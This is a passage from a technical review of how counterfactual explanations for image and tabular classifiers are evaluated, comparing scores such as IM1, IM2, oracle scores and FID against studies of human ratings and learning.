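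Hvilshøj and colleagues also looked for single images with misleading scores. In one case, two counterfactuals were meant to turn a 7 into a 9. One looked like a 9 and the other still looked like a 7, but the one that still looked like a 7 was about ten times closer to the original. In another case, a 1 was changed into a 7 in one counterfactual and a 0 in another. Both looked equally realistic, but the 7 had half the IM1 of the 0. They suggest that digits with more white pixels are harder to reconstruct. The two scores also depend on different target-class networks. They recommend using IM1 only as an average over many images.

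The clearest error is that IM2 was better for an almost completely black image than for a readable 8. IM2 generally improved (lower is better) as a counterfactual's pixels were darkened. A black image contains almost nothing to rebuild, so the target-class network and the all-digit network produce nearly the same output. A method could therefore improve its IM2 by erasing the digit. Together with Schut and colleagues' check, this is good reason not to use IM2 to judge single images, even though its averages put the three methods in a sensible order on MNIST.

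### The effect of pixel scaling

Researchers store grey-scale pixels either as numbers from −0.5 to 0.5 or as numbers from 0 to 1. The choice has no effect on what a person sees. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same MNIST counterfactuals both ways, training new autoencoders and a new oracle for each scale:

| Method | IM2 × 100, −0.5 to 0.5 | IM2 × 100, 0 to 1 | Oracle score, −0.5 to 0.5 | Oracle score, 0 to 1 |
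|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0.55 | 2.46 | 73.4% | 48.3% |
| Prototype search | 0.53 | 1.94 | 37.7% | 38.5% |
| ECINN | 0.17 | 1.47 | 93.1% | 91.9% |

The best method was the same on both scales for every score, so comparisons within one experiment are fairly safe, but comparisons between experiments are not. For example, someone who took the prototype search's IM2 from a paper using the first scale and ECINN's from a paper using the second would conclude that the prototype search was nearly three times better.

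Hvilshøj and colleagues think that scaling helps to explain why Mahajan and colleagues' IM2 values differ from those of Van Looveren and Klaise by about a factor of ten. But Mahajan and colleagues used the scale from 0 to 1, which made IM2 higher in this experiment, and their values were lower, so something else must be involved. The prototype search's IM2 here was 0.0053, while Van Looveren and Klaise, with the same scale and autoencoder design, reported 0.109 and 0.126 for the two versions with both prototypes and the prediction term. This gap of more than a factor of 20 probably reflects differences in how the networks were trained.

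More worrying, the plain search's oracle score fell from 73% to 48% on the same images when only the oracle changed. One plausible reason is that an oracle trained on the first scale, which the explained classifier also used, shared more of that classifier's weaknesses. The score for ECINN, whose changes are visible, hardly moved. The plain search's 95% confidence interval was less than one percentage point either way, because it covers variation between images but not between oracles. A published oracle score with a narrow interval can thus be off by 25 points for reasons unrelated to the counterfactuals.

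### Faces

IM1 and IM2 were no longer useful on CelebA-HQ. The three methods had almost equal mean IM1 scores, and ECINN, the most realistic method, had the worst. The widths of the confidence intervals round to zero, so adding more faces would not have corrected the order. IM2 also ranked ECINN last, but by a negligible margin.

In one example, Hvilshøj and colleagues compared three attempts to add makeup to the same face, two made by searches and one by ECINN. They found ECINN's image the easiest to interpret, but its IM1 was worse, at 1.12 compared with 1.00 for both searches. IM2 was slightly better for ECINN than for the plain search, so the two scores ranked those two images in opposite orders.

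FID favoured the plain search on digits but ranked ECINN clearly first on faces, the reverse of IM1's pattern. A score can pass on either kind of image and fail on the other, so validation on MNIST does not justify using a score on photographs.

The oracle score again ranked ECINN first, but only narrowly. ECINN scored 90% and the plain search 83%, even though the plain search's changes were tiny and looked adversarial. Including the counterfactuals that never changed the explained classifier's decision widens the gap slightly, to 89% against 80% of all attempts. Reporting only the 83% would give the impression that the plain search had put makeup on most of the faces. Hvilshøj and colleagues count the result as a success because the order is right, but it is a weak success for a score they designed to resist tiny changes.

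LVS gave more detail. ECINN had larger effects than the searches on the predictions for makeup, lipstick and attractiveness, which tend to go together in these data. Its effects on smiling and high cheekbones were about as small as theirs. The prototype search had less effect on all five labels, which Hvilshøj and colleagues take as a sign that its changes work only on the classifier it attacked.

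"On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals" recommends reporting a realism score such as FID together with LVS or the oracle score. This works on the faces, where FID and the oracle score agree. On the digits, the plain search gets the better FID and ECINN gets the better oracle score, and the paper's recommendation includes no rule for choosing between them. Reporting both scores helps expose a method that does well on one and very badly on the other, but it doesn't produce a ranking.

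### Good distances from unchanged images

Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 when they compared their method, Mirror-CFE, with five others. Mirror-CFE treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror in the classifier's feature space. It moves an image's features towards their reflection on the other side, and a generator draws the image at each step. They scored two of these images: the first one past the boundary and the full reflection. The MNIST results include validity before and after a slight blur, which should remove faint adversarial changes:

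| Method | Mean pixel change | FID | Validity | Validity after blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.08 | 1.96 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| CEM | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| PGD | 0.42 | 15.62 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| ExpGAN | 0.25 | 26.22 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| C3LT | 0.17 | 8.95 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Mirror-CFE, first past boundary | 0.16 | 3.25 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Mirror-CFE, full reflection | 0.26 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

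REVISE and CEM, an optimisation method that penalises departures from the training data, had the two best FIDs. They also had the best LPIPS, a distance between two images' features in a pretrained network. After looking at the images, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that these good scores may come from adversarial examples. They also report that distances and FID tend to rank methods alike, and that methods with high validity tend to do worse on both.

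The validity column suggests a simpler explanation. An adversarial example has to change the classifier's decision, and only 2% or 3% of these images did. Blurring should also lower the validity of adversarial examples, but it raised the validity of these images. Most of them were therefore failed attempts that got good FID scores because they had stayed close to the original. The same thing happened when Chowdhury and colleagues removed a component of Mirror-CFE that edits fine detail in faces. FID improved from 8.97 to 4.20, while validity fell from 94% to 3%.

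PGD, a standard adversarial attack, changed the decision every time. Chowdhury and colleagues say that it lays noise over the image and fails at realism. FID worked fairly well in this case, ranking PGD well behind Mirror-CFE, although ahead of ExpGAN, whose images they say resemble the target class but not the input.

The blur test did worse. After blurring, PGD's validity was still 0.74 on MNIST, higher than ExpGAN's 0.61. On microscope images of blood cells it was still 0.99, level with Mirror-CFE's. PGD's noise is evidently too strong or too coarse for a slight blur to remove.

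Mirror-CFE's own images provide another check. Among the examples they display, Chowdhury and colleagues judged the first image past the boundary to be adversarial for two of three pairs of clothing items and for the blood cells, and they preferred the full reflection. Yet the first image did better on all of their automatic scores. On clothing, it had the better FID (2.80 against 4.40), and 99% of such images stayed valid after blurring, compared with 96% of the full reflections. On blood cells, its FID was also better (86.0 against 132.9). The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the judgement rests on a few selected pictures and the scores on whole test sets.

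### Where the known answers came from

Most of these tests depend on the researchers' own view of the images. Hvilshøj and colleagues, who invented ECINN, decided that its counterfactuals were the realistic ones. They recruited no raters and did not hide which method had produced which image. Most people would probably agree with them about the digits they print, but the faces are less certain. In the original ECINN paper, Hvilshøj and colleagues admit that some faces look unrealistic when the method adds or removes a smile, with odd mouths and small artefacts, which they attribute to low resolution and limited computing power. If the makeup images have similar flaws, their low rank on IM1 might be partly right.

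The methods also explained different classifiers, an ordinary convolutional network for both searches and an invertible network for ECINN. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in scores may therefore come from the classifiers and not the methods. This matters most for the oracle score, because the oracle had the same design as the convolutional network. Adversarial changes from the two searches were more likely to transfer to it, which may have inflated the plain search's 83% on faces. ECINN scored higher without this advantage, so the ranking is probably correct, although the size of the gap may be inaccurate.

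The tests also compare only three methods, so a score that ranked them at random would put ECINN first a third of the time. The score could fail on any of the three datasets (FakeMNIST, MNIST and CelebA-HQ), but each test compares the same three methods, so the tests are not independent.

One way to improve the design is to remove part of a good method and keep the classifier and everything else the same. In 2025, Bender and colleagues removed the step that keeps images realistic from their own method and tested it on synthetic images of a square against a background. The non-adversarial rate, which is measured by testing counterfactuals on a distilled copy of the classifier, fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. Gain, the improvement from using the counterfactuals to repair the classifier, fell from 93.4% to 32.8%. Because only one step changed, the fall in the non-adversarial rate is cleaner evidence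 that this score detects adversarial changes than a comparison between unrelated methods.

Another method is to plant the answer in the data, as in FakeMNIST. Bender and colleagues used synthetic images of a square that differ only in the brightness of the square and the background and in the square's horizontal and vertical position. They made the two brightnesses correlate, and the classifier learned to rely on the background because it covers more pixels. A counterfactual that explains this classifier should therefore change the background. They could check this from the known properties, without anyone judging the images.

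A planted answer of this kind can show whether a counterfactual changes the feature the classifier uses, but not whether a person can interpret the change. In FakeMNIST, the correct counterfactual moves one white dot in the corner of the image and leaves the digit unchanged. Someone who did not know how the labels worked would probably see two copies of the same image, and Hvilshøj and colleagues enlarge that corner in their figures so that readers can find the dot. A method could therefore score perfectly on FakeMNIST with counterfactuals that most people would find useless as explanations.

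## Studies that compare the scores with people's ratings

Researchers can also check a score by comparing it with people's ratings of the same counterfactuals. Liedeker and colleagues did this for tabular data in March 2026. They computed seven common scores for 85 counterfactuals and looked at whether the scores agreed with ratings from 167 people.

### Seven scores and 167 raters

The study used three public data sets. In the first, the classifier sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. In the second, it uses people's eating habits and physical condition to assign them to one of seven levels of obesity. In the third, it predicts heart disease from clinical measurements. The classifier combined many decision trees, and every counterfactual came from Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype search. The search found valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 test mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in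 the obesity data, and 25 of 60 heart patients. The researchers used all 25 from the heart data and 30 from each of the other two sets. To keep the sample varied, they grouped the counterfactuals by score and drew from every group.

Each participant rated 12 counterfactuals, shown in tables with the changed features highlighted. For each one, they answered five questions about whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The accuracy question is about the classifier, but the answers to all five mostly rose and fell together, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into a combined quality score. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

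They compared these ratings with seven scores:

| Score | What it measures | Meant to be better |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed | Lower |
| Proximity | Total size of the changes | Lower |
| Closeness | Distance to the nearest training examples | Lower |
| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class, relative to the predicted class | Higher |
| Oracle score | Target-class probability from the explained classifier, times that from a second classifier | Higher |
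| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to each other | Higher |
| Completeness | How much of the weight of the five most important features falls on features that changed | Higher |

The oracle score here is the graded variant, not the share of agreements that Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed. Neither classifier's probabilities were calibrated. Liedeker and colleagues say this does little harm because they use rank-based correlations, which are unaffected by any distortion that preserves the order. But they also describe their correlations as Pearson correlations, which such distortions can change. Even rank-based correlations could be affected, because distorting one of two probabilities can change the order of their products.

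Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. The correlation was 0.307 (95% confidence interval about 0.10 to 0.49), so the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations, including the oracle score's, were between −0.1 and 0.1.

Within single data sets, some correlations were larger, but they pointed in different directions:

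| Data | Scores that correlated with several ratings | Correlations | Liedeker and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Sparsity, proximity, closeness, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 | People prefer fewer and smaller changes |
| Obesity | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 | People prefer fuller explanations |
| Heart disease | None | Weak, mixed signs | No consistent preference |

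The last column is correct only if the researchers reversed the rating scale before the analysis, which the paper does not report. Participants answered from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"). If the scale was not reversed, all the preferences are the other way round, so raters of mushrooms would prefer larger changes, and a higher trust score would go with worse ratings. The strength of the correlations and the disagreement between data sets are the same either way.

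Diversity is the clearest case of this disagreement, because it correlated negatively with satisfaction on the mushroom data set and positively on the obesity data set. Even the weakest correlations in the two ranges, −0.38 and 0.37, differ by almost three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Pooling the data sets lets such opposite effects cancel out, which partly explains why the pooled correlations are so small. Someone choosing a score for a new data set would not know whether to expect a positive or negative correlation with satisfaction.

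Researchers often report several scores together, on the assumption that they complement each other. Liedeker and colleagues therefore tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the seven scores, using five kinds of statistical model. They measured success by $R^2$ on counterfactuals that the model had not seen:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

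Here $y_i$ is the rating of a counterfactual, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted rating, and $\bar y$ is the average rating. Perfect predictions give 1, always guessing the average gives 0, and worse predictions give negative values. Linear regression averaged −1.25. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did best, but still averaged −0.47.

The paper presents satisfaction ratings for the heart data as a representative example of these results, but they are a favourable one. Random forests averaged 0.07 for these ratings and reached 0.33 with the best combination of three scores. The 0.33 is the best of 127 attempts, so some of it is probably luck. Using more than three or four scores made the predictions worse.

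### What the weak correlations can rule out

The failed predictions are weaker evidence against the scores than they seem. Each model learned from only 20 to 24 counterfactuals, with up to seven scores as inputs. With so little data, a model will fit chance patterns in the sample and may predict badly even if the scores carry some information.

The small samples also make weak correlations hard to detect. With 30 counterfactuals, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level. If the real correlation were 0.30, a study of this size would detect it only about 36% of the time. Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge that each data set is large enough to detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. They argue that this is sufficient because a score that correlates with ratings at less than 0.3 would have little practical use.

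That argument overlooks the unreliability of the ratings. The paper reports low agreement between individual raters and modest reliability for their averages, without giving figures. Random disagreement makes a correlation look smaller than it is. A standard formula from psychological testing, the attenuation formula, shows by how much:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{score}}\;\rho_{\text{rating}}}$$

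Each $\rho$ is a reliability, the share of the variation in a measurement that is not random error. A formula applied to a fixed classifier returns the same value every time, so $\rho_{\text{score}}$ is close to 1. For the ratings, averaging helps a great deal. If one person's ratings have a reliability of only 0.05, the average of 24 people has a reliability of

$$\frac{24\times 0.05}{1+23\times 0.05}\approx 0.56$$

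The table shows the effect for three assumed reliabilities of the averaged ratings:

| Reliability of the average | A true correlation of 0.50 appears as | An observed 0.307 implies | An observed 0.10 implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

If the ratings' reliability is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.50 shrinks to 0.35, and a study with 30 counterfactuals would fail to detect it more than half the time. Even a large effect could therefore have gone undetected in the individual data sets. The trust score may also match people's opinions better than its correlation of 0.307 suggests. But in the pooled data, the correlations for the other six scores would stay weak even after correcting for unreliable ratings. With a reliability of just 0.3, an observed correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a true one of only 0.18, although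 sampling error means the true one could be somewhat higher.

The study is also limited because all the counterfactuals were valid and came from one method. The prototype search is designed to stay near typical members of the target class, so its counterfactuals probably vary less in closeness and trust score than a set from several methods would. Less variation in a score weakens its correlation with ratings. For example, if a score correlates with ratings at 0.6 across many methods, and one method's counterfactuals have half the usual spread in that score, the correlation within that method falls to about 0.35. The ratings also varied little, as the combined quality score averaged 2.10 on the four-point scale with a spread of 0.22.

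Researchers mostly use these scores to compare methods, and a study of one method cannot test that use. A score might separate very good methods from very bad ones even if it fails to rank 30 similar counterfactuals. The study's results make it unlikely that any of the seven scores can replace lay people's opinions of individual counterfactuals across different tables. They provide little evidence about images or about IM1 and IM2, which the study did not include, although the trust score is similar in form to IM1.

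### Distance and willingness to act

Sparsity and proximity rest on the idea that people want small changes. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this by asking people to choose between two ways of getting a rejected loan approved. The applications had five features: income, credit score, type of employment, education and the amount requested. Ordinary proximity adds up the changes after dividing each by the feature's range. Weighted proximity also multiplies each change by its difficulty, $w_i$:

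$$\mathrm{WeightedProximity}(x,x')=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\mathrm{Range}_i}$$

In a pilot, 20 online workers each judged 20 pairs. The researchers picked pairs in which one option had the better ordinary proximity and the other had the better weighted proximity, using weights they set themselves. Participants chose the option with the better ordinary proximity about 64% of the time, and the option with fewer changes about 69% of the time. The 64% applies only to pairs on which the two formulas disagree, so it does not measure the general accuracy of proximity. It mainly shows that ordinary proximity predicted participants' choices better than proximity weighted by the researchers' guesses about difficulty.

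The workers' comments suggested that the guesses failed because people differ in how readily they would change each feature. When ranking the five features this way, one participant put credit score second and another put it last. The main study therefore estimated separate weights for each person. In the first of two video interviews, 41 participants chose between 25 pairs of options, and a statistical model turned each person's choices into five weights. In the second interview, participants chose between an option that was better by their own weights and one that was better by ordinary proximity, and they picked the first kind 80.2% of the time.

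Participants also had limits on how large a change they would accept. The interviewer took an option that someone had accepted and raised the required change step by step until the person refused. One participant ruled out any credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Round numbers made no difference, although the researchers had expected people to like them.

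From these results, Choudhury and colleagues built the Acceptability and Weighted Proximity model. It discards every option that exceeds one of a person's limits, then predicts that the person will choose the remaining option with the lowest weighted proximity. It was right in 27 of 32 cases, or 84%. The study included 369 such scenarios, but participants found both options acceptable in only these 32, so the others offered no real choice to predict. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly lie between about 68% and 93%. The researchers tested the model on the same data that had inspired it, which they acknowledge may inflate the result.

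The model needs answers from each user before it can compute anything, so it is not a proxy score in the usual sense. But the personal weights suggest another interpretation of the low agreement among Liedeker and colleagues' raters. The attenuation formula treats disagreement as noise, although some of it may reflect stable differences between people. If so, adding raters would make the average more precise but would not make it a good description of any individual rater.

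In a more realistic study, *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima asked 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan to imagine applying for one. Participants submitted 16 facts about themselves, such as their position, working hours and education. About two weeks later, each received a rejection and five counterfactuals, which were profiles of other people to aim for. One counterfactual required the fewest changes, another required the smallest total change, and three were random. Participants rated on seven-point scales whether each was a reasonable explanation of the rejection and whether they would carry it out.

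After removing counterfactuals with changes that participants considered impossible, the researchers analysed 1,738 sets of ratings. Neither sparsity nor proximity was significantly related to participants' acceptance of the explanation. Participants were most willing to act on the smallest changes. Their willingness fell as the changes grew, then stayed roughly constant, so a plan with ten changes was about as unattractive as one with seven.

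The comments help explain the difference between the two ratings. One participant was told that the loan would have been approved with a university degree instead of a junior college one. They wrote "That's it?" and rejected the explanation. Another participant gave full marks to a counterfactual that turned an ordinary employee into a company president, because the careers were so different. Small changes are easy to make, but they can seem too trivial to be the reason a loan was refused.

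The sceptics in this experiment were right, because the lender's hidden rule rejected any loan above a quarter of the applicant's annual income, and every applicant had asked for a third. Tominaga and colleagues left income out of the profiles so that it would not dominate every counterfactual. The people in the counterfactuals earned enough to pass, but changing only the listed features would not have changed the decision. The experiment therefore shows that closeness does not make people accept an explanation that omits the real reason, though it might still matter when the explanation is correct. This problem has less effect on the result about willingness to act, since people can judge how hard a plan is without knowing whether it would work.

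### Which qualities satisfy people

If people care about more than a small distance, they should prefer methods designed for several goals. Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, in *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), compared Wachter and colleagues' search with CARE, which is also designed to stay near real data, change related features together, and respect limits on what can change. Of 135 respondents, 113 preferred CARE. Respondents also found its suggestions less surprising, more realistic and more sensible.

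The comparison favoured CARE in several ways. Every respondent saw CARE's explanation first, and it contained five suggestions, while the older method's contained only one. Spreitzer and colleagues had also told CARE never to lower a person's age, but gave the older method no such rule. On data about school pupils, the older method often advised them to become younger. On data about adult incomes, it often advised people to become older, which requires no effort. On the income data, the two methods' ratings differed significantly only on whether the number and variety of suggestions were sufficient. Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from the rule about age.

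Domnich and colleagues looked for the qualities behind such preferences with CounterEval, a set of 30 counterfactuals in plain language. In one, a woman with a high-school education who works 20 hours a week would earn above the average if she had a bachelor's degree. The researchers took the scenarios from the output of real methods and altered some to include clearly good examples and clearly bad ones, such as recommendations to change a person's age or lower their education. Each of 206 people rated every scenario for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, and the researchers excluded 10 people for careless answers.

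Average satisfaction ranged from 1.40 to 5.21 on a six-point scale. The standard deviation between scenarios was about 22% of the scale's range, compared with about 7% for the combined ratings in Liedeker and colleagues' study. People can tell good counterfactuals from bad ones when the differences are large. Computing the usual scores for a set this varied would test them more fairly, but CounterEval has only 30 items, and the altered ones no longer come directly from a method.

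In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used the seven ratings to predict satisfaction. Feasibility (whether the changes are realistic and practical) and trust (whether the rater believes the changes would work) had by far the largest effects. This trust rating is unrelated to the computed trust score. One more point on either feasibility or trust raised predicted satisfaction by about 0.36 points, with the other ratings held constant. Completeness added 0.17, complexity 0.08 and consistency 0.07, while fairness had no clear effect. Together, the ratings explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and about 72% for scenarios not used to fit the model. Without feasibility and trust, the figure was 58%.

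These percentages probably overstate how well the qualities explain satisfaction, because the same person gave all eight ratings of a scenario, and someone who dislikes an explanation is likely to rate it low on everything. Domnich and colleagues found that feasibility, trust, consistency, completeness and fairness mostly reflect one general impression. Understandability had a slightly negative coefficient (−0.07), more likely because the ratings overlap than because people dislike clarity.

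Complexity was the quality most independent of the others, and raters found the scenarios slightly too simple on average. The paper cites findings that people often prefer explanations with several causes, and that doctors preferred those with the most causes. Like the experiments by Förster and colleagues, these findings are evidence against using sparsity as a score.

The paper also reports that raters with different rating patterns differed in medical background (p = 0.016) and experience with machine learning (p = 0.030). These were two of six comparisons, and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple testing. The evidence that experts rate counterfactuals differently is therefore tentative.

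CounterEval compares ratings with other ratings, so it does not validate any computed score. It does suggest that the scores leave out what a person can do and what they believe causes the outcome. Feasibility and trust depend on these, while most scores measure distances or a classifier's output. This gap matters most for loans and similar decisions, where people may need to act on the explanation. Nobody has to act on an image of a 9 that has been changed into a 4, so ratings of digits may depend much more on how the image looks.

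### Ratings of counterfactual images

Two studies of image methods collected people's ratings as well as scores. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of changing an ImageNet photograph so that it shows something similar, such as a different kind of dog. Their own method, DVCE, uses the classifier being explained to steer a diffusion model. An earlier sparse method alters the pixels directly, within a limited distance of the original. The third method, Blended Diffusion, is an image-editing technique that they adapted to produce counterfactuals.

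Twenty researchers from machine learning and related fields, none of whom worked on visual counterfactuals, rated 44 of them. They marked which images had meaningful features of the target class, which looked realistic, and which showed subtle but understandable changes. The table sets their answers beside FID and the feature distance LPIPS. Lower is meant to be better for both:

| Method | FID | LPIPS | Meaningful | Realistic | Subtle |
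|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 17.6 | 0.35 | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% |
| Sparse method | 25.6 | 0.20 | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 27.9 | 0.58 | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% |

The method with the worst FID, a score meant to measure realism, produced the images that people most often called realistic. Augustin and colleagues explain that raters could find an image realistic whether or not it showed the target class. In one case, Blended Diffusion was meant to turn a siamang, a kind of ape, into a gorilla, but it left the photograph unchanged. 80% of raters found the result realistic and only 20% found it meaningful.

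How they computed FID supports this explanation. They divided the ImageNet classes into two groups, turned photographs from each group into classes from the other, and compared the results with real photographs from the target group. Unaltered photographs scored 41.5, far worse than any of the methods, so this version of FID gives a worse score to images that stay in their original class, however realistic they are. It ranks the three methods in the same order as the "meaningful" column, so it may be a better guide to whether the target class is visible than to realism. With only three methods, though, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. The two rankings also come from different samples, because the researchers computed FID on about 10,000 images and people rated only 44 of them.

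LPIPS ranked the methods in the same order as the raters did for subtlety. Väth and colleagues recommend LPIPS for measuring how close a counterfactual stays to the original, because they consider pixel-by-pixel distances a poor match for human perception. However, all three pixel distances that Augustin and colleagues computed give the same order as LPIPS, so the ratings do not help to choose between LPIPS and pixel distances.

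*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) compared an oracle with people on the same images. The paper's method, DiVE, looks for changes to a face that mislead the explained classifier but leave the attribute it should detect unchanged. For example, it might change a smiling person's hair so that a faulty smile classifier no longer detects the smile. To check whether the attribute had stayed the same, the researchers used an oracle based on a face-recognition network trained on about ten times as much data as the explained classifier.

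Rodríguez and colleagues then asked 20 people from various countries whether the attribute was present in valid counterfactuals made from 160 photographs. The images came from four versions of DiVE and from an earlier method, xGEM+. The correlation between the people's answers and the oracle's ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, depending on the method. The researchers point out that all five correlations are statistically significant, but the correlations are weak. If the people and the oracle had each answered yes half the time, they would have agreed on 59% to 69% of the images, compared with 50% by guessing.

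The test was hard because half of the original photographs were borderline cases, to which the oracle had assigned a confidence of 0.4 or 0.6, and some attributes, such as attractiveness, are matters of taste. Asking the same people about the unaltered photographs would show how much of the disagreement came from the counterfactuals. Even so, the oracle agrees with people too weakly for researchers to rely on it to judge whether a particular counterfactual succeeded.

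The oracle score might still rank methods correctly. DiVE aims to produce images on which people disagree with the explained classifier. People disagreed with it on 38.4% of xGEM+'s images and 41.9% of those from the best version of DiVE. In a separate experiment with a classifier that detects whether a face is young, the oracle scores for the same two methods were 18.6% and 51.1%. The percentages are not directly comparable because the experiments used different attributes. DiVE did better in both, but its oracle score was nearly three times that of xGEM+, while the results from people differed by only 3.5 percentage points.

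## Studies of what people produce and learn with counterfactuals

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether people's ratings show how much an explanation taught them. The 189 online participants had to learn when someone should start claiming a US Social Security pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the correct age after each. One group got no explanations. Another got useful ones, for example that a person with a long life expectancy should claim later to get higher monthly payments. The third group got empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 pays this person the most in the long run.

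Participants then took a test without help. Their answers were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 2.87 after none and 3.05 after empty ones. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was significant, although participants also earned larger accuracy bonuses after useful explanations than after none. Satisfaction with the program that gave the explanations was within half a point on a seven-point scale for useful and empty ones, so a proxy score that matched these ratings perfectly would not distinguish the two.

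The wording of the question seems to matter. Participants who said that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), while liking the program was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). However, participants had seen their errors and bonuses during the test, so they may have been reporting how well they had done. Liedeker and colleagues asked "Is the provided explanation satisfying?" without giving a test, so their participants had no results on which to base their answers.

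Counterfactuals can also please people more than they teach them. In *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), 127 people predicted whether an app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. Some saw counterfactuals (for example, John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4), some saw causal explanations (John is over the limit because he drank 4 units), and the rest saw only the app's verdict. After 40 practice cases with feedback, they made predictions for 40 new cases without it.

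| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 |

People made significantly better predictions with counterfactuals than with the verdict alone, but not significantly better than with causal explanations, which they found much less satisfying than counterfactuals. Judging the two kinds of explanation by satisfaction would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference in what people learned. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on insulin doses. Participants who saw contrastive rules reported understanding the system better than participants who saw no explanation did, but they predicted its advice no better and tended to follow it when it was wrong.

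One possible reason is the illusion of explanatory depth. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes this bias as laypeople's overconfidence about how well they understand complex systems. Researchers can avoid relying on self-assessments by recording what people do with counterfactuals.

### How people correct misclassified images

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals instead of judging them. They trained a classifier on MNIST and picked 50 of the 107 test digits it mislabelled. For each digit, 42 computer science students in Dublin saw the wrong label and the right one (for example, 3 and 5). The students then drew or erased pixels to help the classifier label the digit correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest changes possible. Five more students did the same for 30 misclassified sketches from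 QuickDraw, a collection of drawings of everyday objects.

The researchers gave the same images to four search methods: a plain search modelled on Wachter and colleagues' method, CEM, the prototype search and REVISE. All but the plain search also try to keep the edited image near the training data. The researchers averaged everyone's edited versions of each image to get one human answer, and compared the results by three standards of plausibility.

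Proximity was the pixel distance from the original. On MNIST, people's changes were significantly larger than those of every method except REVISE. The students who had been told to change as little as possible did make smaller changes than the others, but still larger ones than the algorithms. Averaging the drawings can't have created this result. If $x$ is the original, $x'_i$ is the version by person $i$, and $\bar{x}'$ is the average of all $n$ versions, then

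$$\lVert \bar{x}'-x\rVert\le\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x'_i-x\rVert$$

The averaged image is no farther from the original than the individual drawings are on average, so the comparison may understate how much people changed.

Representativeness was how well a counterfactual fits the training data, and above all the target class. Delaney and colleagues measured it in several ways, including IM1. One measure is the classifier's average confidence in the target class over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. Another is substitutability, given here as a percentage of what well-chosen real examples achieve. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around an image and around its neighbours. Lower is better for IM1, and higher is better for the rest:

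| Images | Measure | People | Plain search | CEM | Prototype search | REVISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Confidence | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| MNIST | Substitutability | 50.1% | 42.7% | 43.2% | 49.3% | 45.8% |
| MNIST | IM1 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| MNIST | Local outlier factor | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| QuickDraw | Confidence | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
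| QuickDraw | Substitutability | 56.0% | 41.3% | 41.5% | 45.9% | 49.4% |
| QuickDraw | IM1 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| QuickDraw | Local outlier factor | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

People's images did best on confidence and substitutability. Part of the gap in confidence is probably because most of the search methods favour small changes and so end near the boundary between classes, while people had no reason to stop there. People's images ranked only third on the local outlier factor on both data sets. Delaney and colleagues' conclusion that human counterfactuals are much more representative therefore depends on which measure is used.

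Prototypicality was the similarity to typical members of the target class. An algorithm selected a few real examples that together represent the class well, and a measure called Grad-Cos compared each counterfactual with them. If $\nabla_\theta\ell(A)$ is the direction in which training on image $A$ would push the classifier's weights, the similarity of images $A$ and $B$ is the cosine of the angle between their two directions:

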